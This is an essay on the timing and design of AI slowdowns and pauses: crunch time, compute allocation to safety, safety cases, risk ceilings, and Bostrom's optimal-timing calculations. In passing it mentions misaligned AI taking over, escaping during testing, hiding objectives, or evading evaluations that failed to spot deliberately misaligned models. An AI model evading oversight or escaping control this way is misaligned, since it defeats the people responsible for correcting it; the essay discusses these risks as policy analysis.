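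*How to think about slowing AI*, an essay for an online debate about pausing AI, calls the period just before AI becomes critically dangerous "crunch time". It argues that an agreement among the leading companies to slow down during crunch time would be great, but that slowing down too early would be bad, because the companies would use up their lead over less careful rivals. It also argues that a worldwide slowdown of all dangerous AI would be great at any time, since no rival could take advantage of it.

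The essay also warns that an early delay can shorten crunch time if progress afterwards is unusually fast. Suppose, using the numbers above, that a one-year pause in 2027 gives researchers one extra unit of work. If developers then catch up so quickly that the period with strong models lasts nine months instead of twelve, researchers lose 1.25 units. T_c comes nine months later than it would have without the pause, but researchers have done 0.25 units less alignment work by then.

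That might be a reason to save every delay for the end, if people could recognise the end when it came. One reader asked what criteria would show that crunch time had begun, and another thought it already had. According to the essay, people would probably be able to predict crunch time about a year ahead, by noticing that AI systems had nearly dangerous abilities. Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months looks like such a sign.

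A late pause can be a better bet than an early one even if it isn't very reliable. If it would allow five times as much alignment work, it yields more on average as long as it has more than a one-in-five chance of starting in time. But the higher average doesn't help if the pause starts too late, and governments need time to negotiate and verify a pause, so they need to prepare early even if they plan to pause late.

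### Whether slowing AI also slows alignment

The most serious objection to delay is that alignment advances only along with capability. Supporters of a race to build advanced AI can use this to argue that slowing down gains little, since alignment research would slow down too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for thinking this before they reply to it. First, researchers need to study powerful systems, because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over. Second, capable AI systems can do alignment research themselves. OpenAI planned to use them this way in 2023, and Google DeepMind still hopes to use AI to improve human oversight.

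Both reasons concern how capable AI is, though, and neither requires it to keep improving. During a pause, researchers could go on studying the strongest models built so far and giving them work to do. If these reasons are right, they support pausing late. They count against pausing at all only if researchers quickly run out of useful things to do with each generation of models.

*Against racing to AGI* replies that racing gives researchers less time with AI at each level of capability. If a race makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each model or use it before they face a more dangerous one. Competition also pushes companies to put more of their people and AI systems to work on capabilities, so safety research gets a smaller share of both, as well as less time.

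This reply is convincing if the second month with a model is about as useful as the first, but later months may be less useful. Suppose researchers complete four units of alignment work in their first six months with a new generation of models, and half as much in each six months as in the previous six. Developers would normally replace the models after the first six months. Waiting six months longer would add two units and waiting a year longer would add three, but even an endless pause would never add more than four.

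If researchers can learn only a limited amount from each generation, several short pauses would be better than one long one. A single two-year pause would add 3.75 units. Six-month pauses after each of four generations would also take two years, but would add eight. People who want a delay should then prefer rules that slow down every generation, such as waiting periods, to a single long halt.

Nobody has measured how quickly researchers learn all they can from a generation of models. Amodei's "gold mine" remark suggests that they do so slowly. One reader of the essay on crunch time similarly noted that researchers studying how AI works internally were still using models the size of GPT-2, which was years out of date. But another reader doubted that new AI systems would ever help with the harder parts of alignment. People who lack the expertise to solve a problem may also be unable to tell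 which of their AI assistants are competent and honest. If so, strong models speed up alignment less than their makers hope, and time early on is worth nearly as much as time later.

Some alignment work probably falls under each description, so a delay would probably help, but by less than its full length.

### Where the freed chips go

Alignment researchers gain little from extra time if they don't have the chips to run experiments. A company that slows its capabilities research frees a great deal of compute. In Gan's model of how a company divides its compute, the benefit to alignment research depends heavily on where the freed compute goes.

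At full speed, the company in the model spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers, and takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to TED-AI. If the company halves the share for capabilities research, the same progress takes 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the speed of research depends on the square root of compute, and because the company keeps adding chips.

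Safety researchers learn at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

The first half represents what the company learns without devoting any compute to safety, for instance by watching how its models behave in use. The other half grows with the safety share, but doubling the share raises the total rate of learning by only about a fifth. Gan's formulas give these results for four ways of dividing the compute:

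| Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Months to TED-AI | Safety knowledge by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 18.0 | 100 |
| 25% | 5% | 70% | 22.1 | 123 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 18.0 | 172 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | 22.1 | 212 |

The delay adds 23% to what researchers know when TED-AI arrives if the freed chips all go to customers, and more than doubles it if they all go to safety research. The company could also take the chips from its customers and get a 72% gain with no delay.

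Slowing down also has a danger of its own in this model. The monthly risk of catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is safety knowledge. The term *h* is the risk of having a model of this capability in use for a month, and *k* is the risk of training a more capable one. Slower progress spreads the *k* risk over more months without adding to it, but it adds more months of *h*. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, a slowdown would therefore raise the total risk. This applies once AI is already dangerous. A pause below that level avoids the problem, which is a reason not to leave it to the last possible moment.

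Gan finds that a company could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without any delay. Its customers would give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months, and the company would use the freed chips for safety research, mostly early on. The best rule he tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. He recommends doing safety research early because safety knowledge reduces every later risk. But in the main version of his model, he assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive with weak and strong models, and the advice can change if productivity rises quickly as models get stronger.

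These percentages describe his scenario and are not forecasts. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure he adapted from the AI Futures Project's example. Anyone who thinks alignment needs years of slow thought that more chips can't replace should expect less from moving compute and more from delay.

Companies that slow down may well use most of the freed chips for something other than safety. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of their proposal, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. Compute for such research would nearly triple, but the increase would take up only about a sixth of the compute freed.

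Promises to devote compute to safety also have a poor record. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI never gave its alignment team the 20% of compute it had pledged. Governments that require a slowdown would be wise to also require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

### Progress, evaluation and restraint

In Carlsmith's account, three "security factors" keep AI development safe. *Safety progress* is people's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is their ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular development would be. *Capability restraint* is their ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

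In his simple model, AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that people know how to handle. Safety progress widens that range, risk evaluation estimates where it ends, and restraint keeps AI from going beyond it. The original deadline argument in effect assumes no restraint and relies on safety progress alone.

If nobody could move T_c, risk evaluation would be nearly useless, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. A company that learns its next model will be unsafe gains little if it can't stop. And a large part of technical safety research consists of evaluation, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, forecasting progress and checking for hidden objectives. Other research aims to control models that may be misaligned, but most people who work on this admit that the methods will fail beyond a certain level of capability. So a fixed T_c would make much of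 the research that the argument is meant to speed up far less valuable.

Using a pause well also depends on safety research. Governments that can stop AI development but can't evaluate its risks won't know when to stop it. If nobody makes progress on safety during the pause, they will never have a good reason to end it.

Carlsmith thinks people should at least acquire the option of restraint, which he calls "building the brakes", in case stronger evidence shows they need it. Using the brakes is a separate decision. He also distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops all further progress, from "green-lighting", which lets development continue once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler to design, since governments don't have to agree on what counts as safe. But if they can't keep everyone stopped for long, they will soon have to decide what may go ahead.

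### From a date to a condition

A larger change is to the goal itself. As long as T_c is fixed, the goal is to have alignment ready *by* a certain date, say 2029. Once people can hold AI back, they can aim instead to ensure that nobody builds dangerous AI *until* alignment is ready.

Let T₀ be the date when developers would reach the dangerous level if nobody stopped them. If everyone kept to this rule, the actual date would be

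T_c = max(T₀, T_a),

the later of the two. Alignment would come first, or at the same time, whatever the dates turned out to be.

A pause of fixed length can't guarantee that alignment will be ready before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose AI would become dangerous at the end of 2029 without a pause, and governments agree on a three-year pause because they expect alignment to be ready at the end of 2032. If it isn't ready until 2034, AI becomes dangerous two years too soon. If it is ready in 2030, everyone waits two years longer than necessary. If dangerous AI were instead held back until alignment was ready, it would arrive in 2034 in the first case and 2030 in the second, and nobody would have to forecast either date correctly.

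Nobody knows how long a government that promises to wait until alignment is solved would have to wait. If alignment is impossible, the government has agreed to a permanent ban. Such a condition also has to bind every developer that could reach the dangerous level of capability, just as a pause does.

Several existing proposals work this way, usually with a series of conditions of the form "if AI can do this, then developers must do that" instead of a single condition for all dangerous AI. In 2023, several companies began voluntarily publishing policies for managing severe risks from their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, so some of the sixteen had not yet kept their promise. The 2024 version found that every policy it examined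 used capability thresholds.

Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss have the same structure. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki hopes for a series of limits, the first of which developers could pass only after reaching a stated milestone. Kaplan points out that each company could adopt such limits on its own.

IFP's proposed risk thresholds for automated AI research are also conditions. A company that crossed one would have a reason to shift chips and staff toward making AI safer, preparing society for AI's effects, or bringing existing AI into wider use. IFP thinks thresholds could help people reach a compromise when they disagree about how far AI research will speed up. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

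The speed could also vary continuously. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm their institutions. He thinks an outright pause would probably be a blunder, because developers might have to resume in a worse position. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters can claim benefits it would not have and opponents can attack things nobody wants.

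The most direct rule would limit risk itself. In August the AI Futures Project gave the example of limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to about 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk. A company could stay under the limit by slowing down, choosing a safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Unlike a constant cap on compute, such a rule would slow AI most when it was most dangerous.

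One per cent a month is an enormous risk. If three companies each took that risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months. American regulators require an aircraft's chance of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per hour of flight. The group chose its figure as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, and did not suggest anyone should be comfortable with it.

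### Whether anyone can judge readiness

Under all these rules, somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. A common proposal is for the company to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors would then accept or reject it. Carlsmith thinks companies whose AI might kill everyone should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that going ahead without a neutral party's approval should be illegal.

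Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, and companies would press them hard to say yes. Companies would probably carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

A rough calculation shows how accurate the auditors would have to be. Suppose half the models that companies submit are safe, and auditors approve all of these. If they also approve 60% of the unsafe ones because they can't tell the difference, only 62.5% of approved models will be safe, compared with 50% of those submitted. For 99% of approved models to be safe, auditors could approve only about one in a hundred unsafe models. They seem far from meeting that standard, since standard tests recently failed to distinguish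 ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

Westover's other objections would apply even if auditors never made a mistake. A company that plans to stop only when a model is too dangerous to deploy may find stopping harder than it expected. If its security is poor, somebody could steal the nearly dangerous model or the methods for making it. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down today at its own expense is more convincing, and gives governments more time to negotiate.

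Westover therefore wants simple limits first. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or do that research only with models made before February 2026. Or the government might cap the compute a company uses for AI research, perhaps at 10% of the compute it used for all purposes at the end of 2026, or at zero. An auditor can check these limits without deciding whether a model is safe. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and work on alignment, researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment, and governments would try to agree on an international ban that lasted until people knew how to build powerful AI safely.

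This is less of a reversal than it looks. In August the same group called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule, but it also said that such a ceiling would need more preparation and that companies would pressure the assessors. The dispute is mainly about what to do before anyone can judge risk well, and Westover has the stronger argument there. A simple limit still slows AI down if the experts are confused, while a safety case may not slow it at all if confused experts approve it.

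Simple limits cannot permanently replace a condition, though. Larsen and Dean think a 15% cap might gain a year, which would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that year to set up something more durable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Whoever lifts a limit also has to decide whether it is safe to lift, and will face the same difficulty as an auditor reading a safety case.

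People could make simple limits work better in the meantime by tying them to capability, which is easier to measure than safety. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that the government test companies' models and adjust the limits on compute as the models improve. For example, a cap might start at 15% and fall to 5% once AI could fully automate software engineering. That would move more of the delay to the period when strong models are available to study. Nobody would have to certify that a model was safe until somebody wanted to raise the cap again.

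## How long a delay is worth having

People who can hold dangerous AI back also have to decide how long to do so. A delay gives alignment researchers more time, but it postpones whatever good the AI would do. The biggest benefit people hope for is medical, since a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

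### A year of delay, counted in lives

At that rate, 62 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as somebody launched it, and an unsafe one would kill everybody. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive, so the delay is worth it for them only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

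More exactly, let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch is today, *p*′ the chance if it is a year from now, and *m* the share of people who die in between. An average person survives both the wait and the launch with probability (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*′), compared with 1 − *p* if nobody waits. The two are equal when

*p* − *p*′ = *m* × (1 − *p*′).

If a launch today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the delay has to cut that by about 0.6 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, a cut of 0.4 points is enough, because half the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

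A year of safety work that lowered the risk from 20% to 18% would pass this test easily, and on average about 115 million more people would survive. But if the risk were already down to 2%, lowering it by a tenth would remove only 0.2 percentage points, and waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

The calculation leaves out several factors. New treatments take years to test and distribute, so a superintelligence would not end most deaths on its first day. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would lead to half as many deaths. Medicine might also improve without it. The risk of waiting varies greatly between people. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year and loses almost nothing by waiting. For an 80-year-old in a rich country the chance is around 5%, so a year's delay would have to cut a 20% risk from superintelligence by about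 four percentage points to leave their overall chance of survival unchanged.

### Bostrom's search for the best date

Bostrom extends this kind of reasoning to delays of any length. He looks for the launch date for superintelligence that would give people alive today the longest life expectancy. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With superintelligence, everybody would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about another 1,400 years. Launching now then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would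 be 33%.

Nobody actually has to choose between now and never, so he then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. People die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best delay is

*t*\* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if this is negative. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives:

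| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

For a given starting risk, the best delay is often longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

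These delays are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own terms. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But most people alive today are fairly young, and the true rate is about 0.75%. If I put that into his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that halves every year rises from 2.6 years to 4.4. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. (That last figure is somewhat too high, since people now alive would get older and die at a faster rate.)

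Some of Bostrom's other refinements lengthen the best delay, and others shorten it. Many people care less about years in the distant future, so a 1,400-year life is worth less to them. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay is zero. People who value their next ten years more than ten years in the far future should be more cautious, though he finds that this doesn't change his overall results much.

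### Hurrying first and pausing afterwards

In a more detailed model, Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers first have the real system to study. Progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months and fairly rapid for about a year, then return to its earlier pace for several years before slowing further.

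The best pause in this model often lasts a few months or a few years. If people can also choose the length of the first phase, shortening it is often best because they reach the productive part of the pause sooner, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He mostly takes the length of the first phase as given, because he thinks it depends on technical difficulty and competition-driven investment. This is a mild version of the premise that nobody can move T_c. His pause begins once the system exists, so T_c may already have passed.

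His advice therefore depends on whether developers can safely keep a finished superintelligence in the laboratory. In the model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it. If it could escape during testing, or if a company used it internally to build its successor, the months after T_c might be the most dangerous. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous during the pause, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But a misaligned superintelligence in the laboratory would be a much greater danger than a doubled death rate.

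He also considers a case where developers test the system each time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20%, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it keeps failing. His assumed tests can identify a very risky system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

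### When future generations count

All of this considers only people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. An *impersonal* view also includes people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and leads to a very different answer.

Suppose that, if humanity survives, a hundred people will live in the future for every person alive today. A catastrophe would then mean about a hundred times as many lives lost, while the number lost to a year's delay would stay the same. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.0075 percentage points, or one chance in 13,000. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom similarly calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

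Even on this view, people shouldn't wait forever, because something else might wipe them out first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, people should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's table. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which is worrying if such people run the AI companies.

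Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is about ethics, and better forecasts of AI won't settle that part. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well as the person-affecting one, but set it aside because the paper was getting so long. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He told a critic that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. That seems fair, but it means that nobody should take his dates as a recommendation.

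### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers the related question of how long people should keep AI running if it makes them richer but each year of use carries the same small risk of extinction.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. They should continue for another year, because the 10% gain outweighs the risk, which they consider as bad as losing 1% × 6 = 6% of their consumption. But as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, the risk offsets the whole gain and they should stop.

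How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing (a logarithmic utility function), they should run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as in another utility function economists often use, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

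Bostrom notes that the result is highly sensitive to this assumption, and that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person may hardly care about a second yacht but would still care about another fifty years of life, so the case for taking large risks with AI depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

In this model the risk stays the same every year, so waiting doesn't make AI any safer. Jones asks how much risk to accept in total, and the model doesn't give a best date for launching a system that is getting safer.

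### Limiting the risk and the delay at once

A government might not try to find the best date at all. It could promise the public that the risk will stay below some level, and promise its companies that they won't lose too much time to a foreign rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both promises. He compares six rules for slowing a company down:

| Rule | What the company must do | What an outsider must check |
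|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and safety research at least a set share of compute | How the company classifies its compute |
| Pause, customers only | Stop all research and serve customers | That no chips are improving models |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capabilities research and give its compute to safety | That the freed chips do safety work |
| Model lag | Do research with a model several months old | Which model the researchers use |
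| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a limit | The risk itself |

All of these rules except the risk ceiling fix the length of the delay, but not how much safer it makes people. If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors in Gan's scenario raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the model lag raises it by 16.8, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. Under the ceiling, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets the ceiling so that the delay is 12 months if research is as productive as he expects. If research is half as productive, the delay is 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months.

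The government has to write the rules before it knows which of these cases it is in, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Suppose it promises to cap the combined risk from three companies at about 4.9% a month and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Development would take 18 months without a slowdown, so researchers have at most 30 months. Before any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so they have to halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes just under three months, so the work takes 17.2 months and fits within the limit. But if research is half as productive as expected, it takes more than 34 months, and the government has to break one of its promises.

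Gan calculates that the company cannot keep both promises under any rule if research is less than 57% as productive as expected. He also describes a plan that lets the company keep both if research is at least 69% as productive. Under this plan, the company uses all its compute for safety research for the first year. Its total compute has quadrupled by the end of that year, so it can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe under this plan is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. The company's customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the services they would have had over five years.

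If the government can be sure that research is at least as productive as expected, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of five years' services. Measuring the productivity of safety research could therefore be very valuable. As in Gan's other models, the percentages are only illustrative, and the plan would fail if lessons from early AI models did not apply to later ones.

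### What else a delay could cost

A pause strict enough to hold worldwide would need somebody to enforce it. Carlsmith is especially worried that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have enough power to create a permanent authoritarian society. If so, even somebody who cares mainly about the distant future can't assume that a delay risks little, because such a society could ruin that future.

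Bostrom warns that a weaker pause might push development to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, it might also push development into the military, where there would be less public oversight. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to pause, since that needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But leads are only a few months, so such a pause would be short. A pause lasting years would need a powerful authority to enforce it.

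Amodei's main objection to stopping is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues share this concern, but they still want the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This plan limits how much ground the United States could lose, provided it could tell in time that the negotiations had failed.

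If governments paused AI and no danger became apparent, the public might conclude that the warnings were false and refuse to support another pause when it mattered. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that a pause now would instead make later ones more likely by showing that it can be done. Both effects seem plausible to me, and which is stronger probably depends on the cost of the first pause, since a short one that did little economic damage would be easier to repeat.

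A long delay could be expensive. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reports that optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. Some people fear that a halt would end that optimism for good.

### A pause that never ends

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, have, argues that two forces drive AI forward: the steady improvement of computer chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and on the mood of the markets, which are easily frightened. Once a pause broke the momentum, it would be hard to restore, and AI would have to rely on better chips alone. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that people should therefore go ahead while they can.

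Bostrom describes another way a pause could become permanent. When launch day arrives, people may feel that tomorrow would be better, and feel the same about every later date. Even if nobody is inconsistent in this way, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, because younger people will have replaced them by the time they are old.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI for an extremely long time, because if superintelligence is so valuable, they are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also finds the worry somewhat arrogant, since it assumes that people today can be trusted with the decision but people in the future can't.

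Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pause would become permanent, and that a future without superintelligence would be half as good as one with a safe superintelligence. If a launch after the pause would still carry a 20% risk of extinction, the pause has to lower the risk by

5% × (50% − 20%) = 1.5 percentage points

to make up for the chance of never restarting. This cost doesn't shrink when future generations count, because they would lose the benefits too. But it disappears if the launch would carry a risk of 50% or more. In that case people would be no worse off if they never launched at all.

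Grace seems right that a collapse in investment would not last forever. Most proposals for a pause let companies keep serving customers, so they would still have revenue. Chips would get cheaper, and resuming development would take less money each year. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture also suggests that the collapse would be temporary.

A pause could be very long without being permanent. The American freeze on new reactors lasted 34 years, even though France was showing that nuclear power was useful. Under a worldwide ban on AI, no country could set such an example, so there would be less pressure to start again. If superintelligence could have saved them, well over a fifth of the people now alive would die because of a 34-year pause. Somebody who cares mainly about people now alive would see that as a disaster almost as bad as never building superintelligence, while somebody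 who cares mainly about the distant future would think the pause well worth it if it made extinction even slightly less likely.

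## Whether safety advocates treat timelines as fate

People who argue about how long to delay AI must think somebody can delay it. *The Stories We Govern By* nonetheless accuses the AI safety movement of treating the arrival of dangerous AI as fate. O'Sullivan (2025) complains in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and claim that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

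### Four attitudes that sound alike

An advocate who says "we have three years to solve alignment" could have any of these attitudes:

- *Fatalism*: nobody can change the date, whatever they do.
- *Price-taking*: other people could change the date, but I can't. Economists use the term for someone too small to affect a market price, like the wheat farmer in the earlier example.
- *Prudent planning*: the date may move, but I should be ready for the earliest plausible one.
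- *Pessimism*: companies and governments could change the date, but they probably won't.

Only fatalism depends on the premise that nobody can move T_c. One person can easily hold the other three attitudes at once. For example, a researcher may think that she has no influence over governments, that they probably won't act, and that she should therefore have something useful ready by 2028.

All four attitudes lead people to say "hurry", so how they talk about deadlines doesn't reveal which attitude they hold. Asking them what a worldwide halt would do, and watching how they behave when the politics change, is more informative.

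| Attitude | Would a worldwide halt delay dangerous AI? | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | No | She ignores political news, even a signed treaty |
| Price-taking | Yes | She would advise a president to do things she doesn't campaign for herself |
| Prudent planning | Yes | She plans for an earlier date than the one she thinks most likely |
| Pessimism | Yes | She changes her plans when a treaty becomes more likely |

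Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerous AI by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. It is prudent for her to aim to finish her work by 2028 because it would be useless once dangerous AI arrived. But if she tells people that AI *will* become dangerous in 2028, she is misreporting her own forecast, and they could reasonably take her for a fatalist.

Pessimism can do as much damage as fatalism if enough people share it. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance if nobody campaigns for it and a 12% chance if a thousand people do. If all thousand give up because they expect a 2% chance, their estimate will be correct, but only because they gave up. So critics can fairly complain about pessimists too, but they would need to show that campaigning could have worked.

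### The reasons people gave Grace

The best evidence that safety advocates treat timelines as fate comes from an insider, Grace, who in December 2022 caricatured the previous 15 years as a conversation. Some people propose to save the world by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it, and find it too hard. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and that they aren't delusional.

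Her strongest complaint was that people in the field met enormous technical difficulties with enormous effort, but treated similar political difficulties as a reason not to start. She admitted that she knew only part of a large community. She said people had thought seriously about related ideas, such as coordinating to slow down at some later stage, but in her experience they had not considered working to slow AI down straight away.

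Grace collected the reasons people gave her, starting with some that Alexander had published. He worried that safety advocates would mostly slow down American companies and the more careful ones, and reckless developers would then win an arms race. Grace replied that people call the situation an arms race without checking the payoffs.

In her simplest game, two players each own 10 units of property and choose whether to build a weapon, which costs 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Now suppose that any building also has a probability *d* of destroying everything. A player who builds alone can expect

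−1 − 10*d* + 10(1 − *d*) = 9 − 20*d*,

compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the other player is going to build anyway, building gives −1 − 10*d* and holding back gives −10.

With these numbers, a player should always build if *d* is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace's example uses 50%, where building alone loses 1 unit on average. She says the payoffs are made up, but they show that a dangerous enough technology doesn't produce an arms race among people who understand the danger. Near-certainty of doom is therefore a poor reason to think that companies will never stop.

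Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work helps the other. In one example, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and one side puts no effort into safety. The other side still does best by putting all its effort into safety and letting its opponent win, because this gets the opponent halfway to full safety. Other inputs would reverse the result, so the model mainly shows that the case for racing is less obvious than it sounds.

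Other people told Grace that worldwide coordination was hopeless. She thinks they were imagining a single treaty that every country always has a reason to break. But people all over the world avoid eating sand because hardly anyone benefits from it. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes, even among people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would look strange. Countries with similar worries about AI might likewise pass similar rules without negotiating. The clothing comparison is weak, though, because people don't give up billions of dollars by wearing modern clothes, as countries might by restricting AI.

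Grace disagreed with people who thought that the public and the experts would never take the danger seriously. She replied that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She had also discussed the subject with Uber drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, and couldn't remember having any trouble. Those conversations are thin evidence, but public opinion has moved toward her view, and most Americans now tell pollsters that slowing AI would be good. Congress has still not passed a law to slow it, so persuading the public may have been easier than getting legislation passed.

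Many safety advocates were also reluctant to campaign for a slowdown because they had friends at AI companies and thought that doing so would betray them. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that regulation would fail and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies. She answered that many AI researchers were worried too, and that none of them had a moral right to endanger the world.

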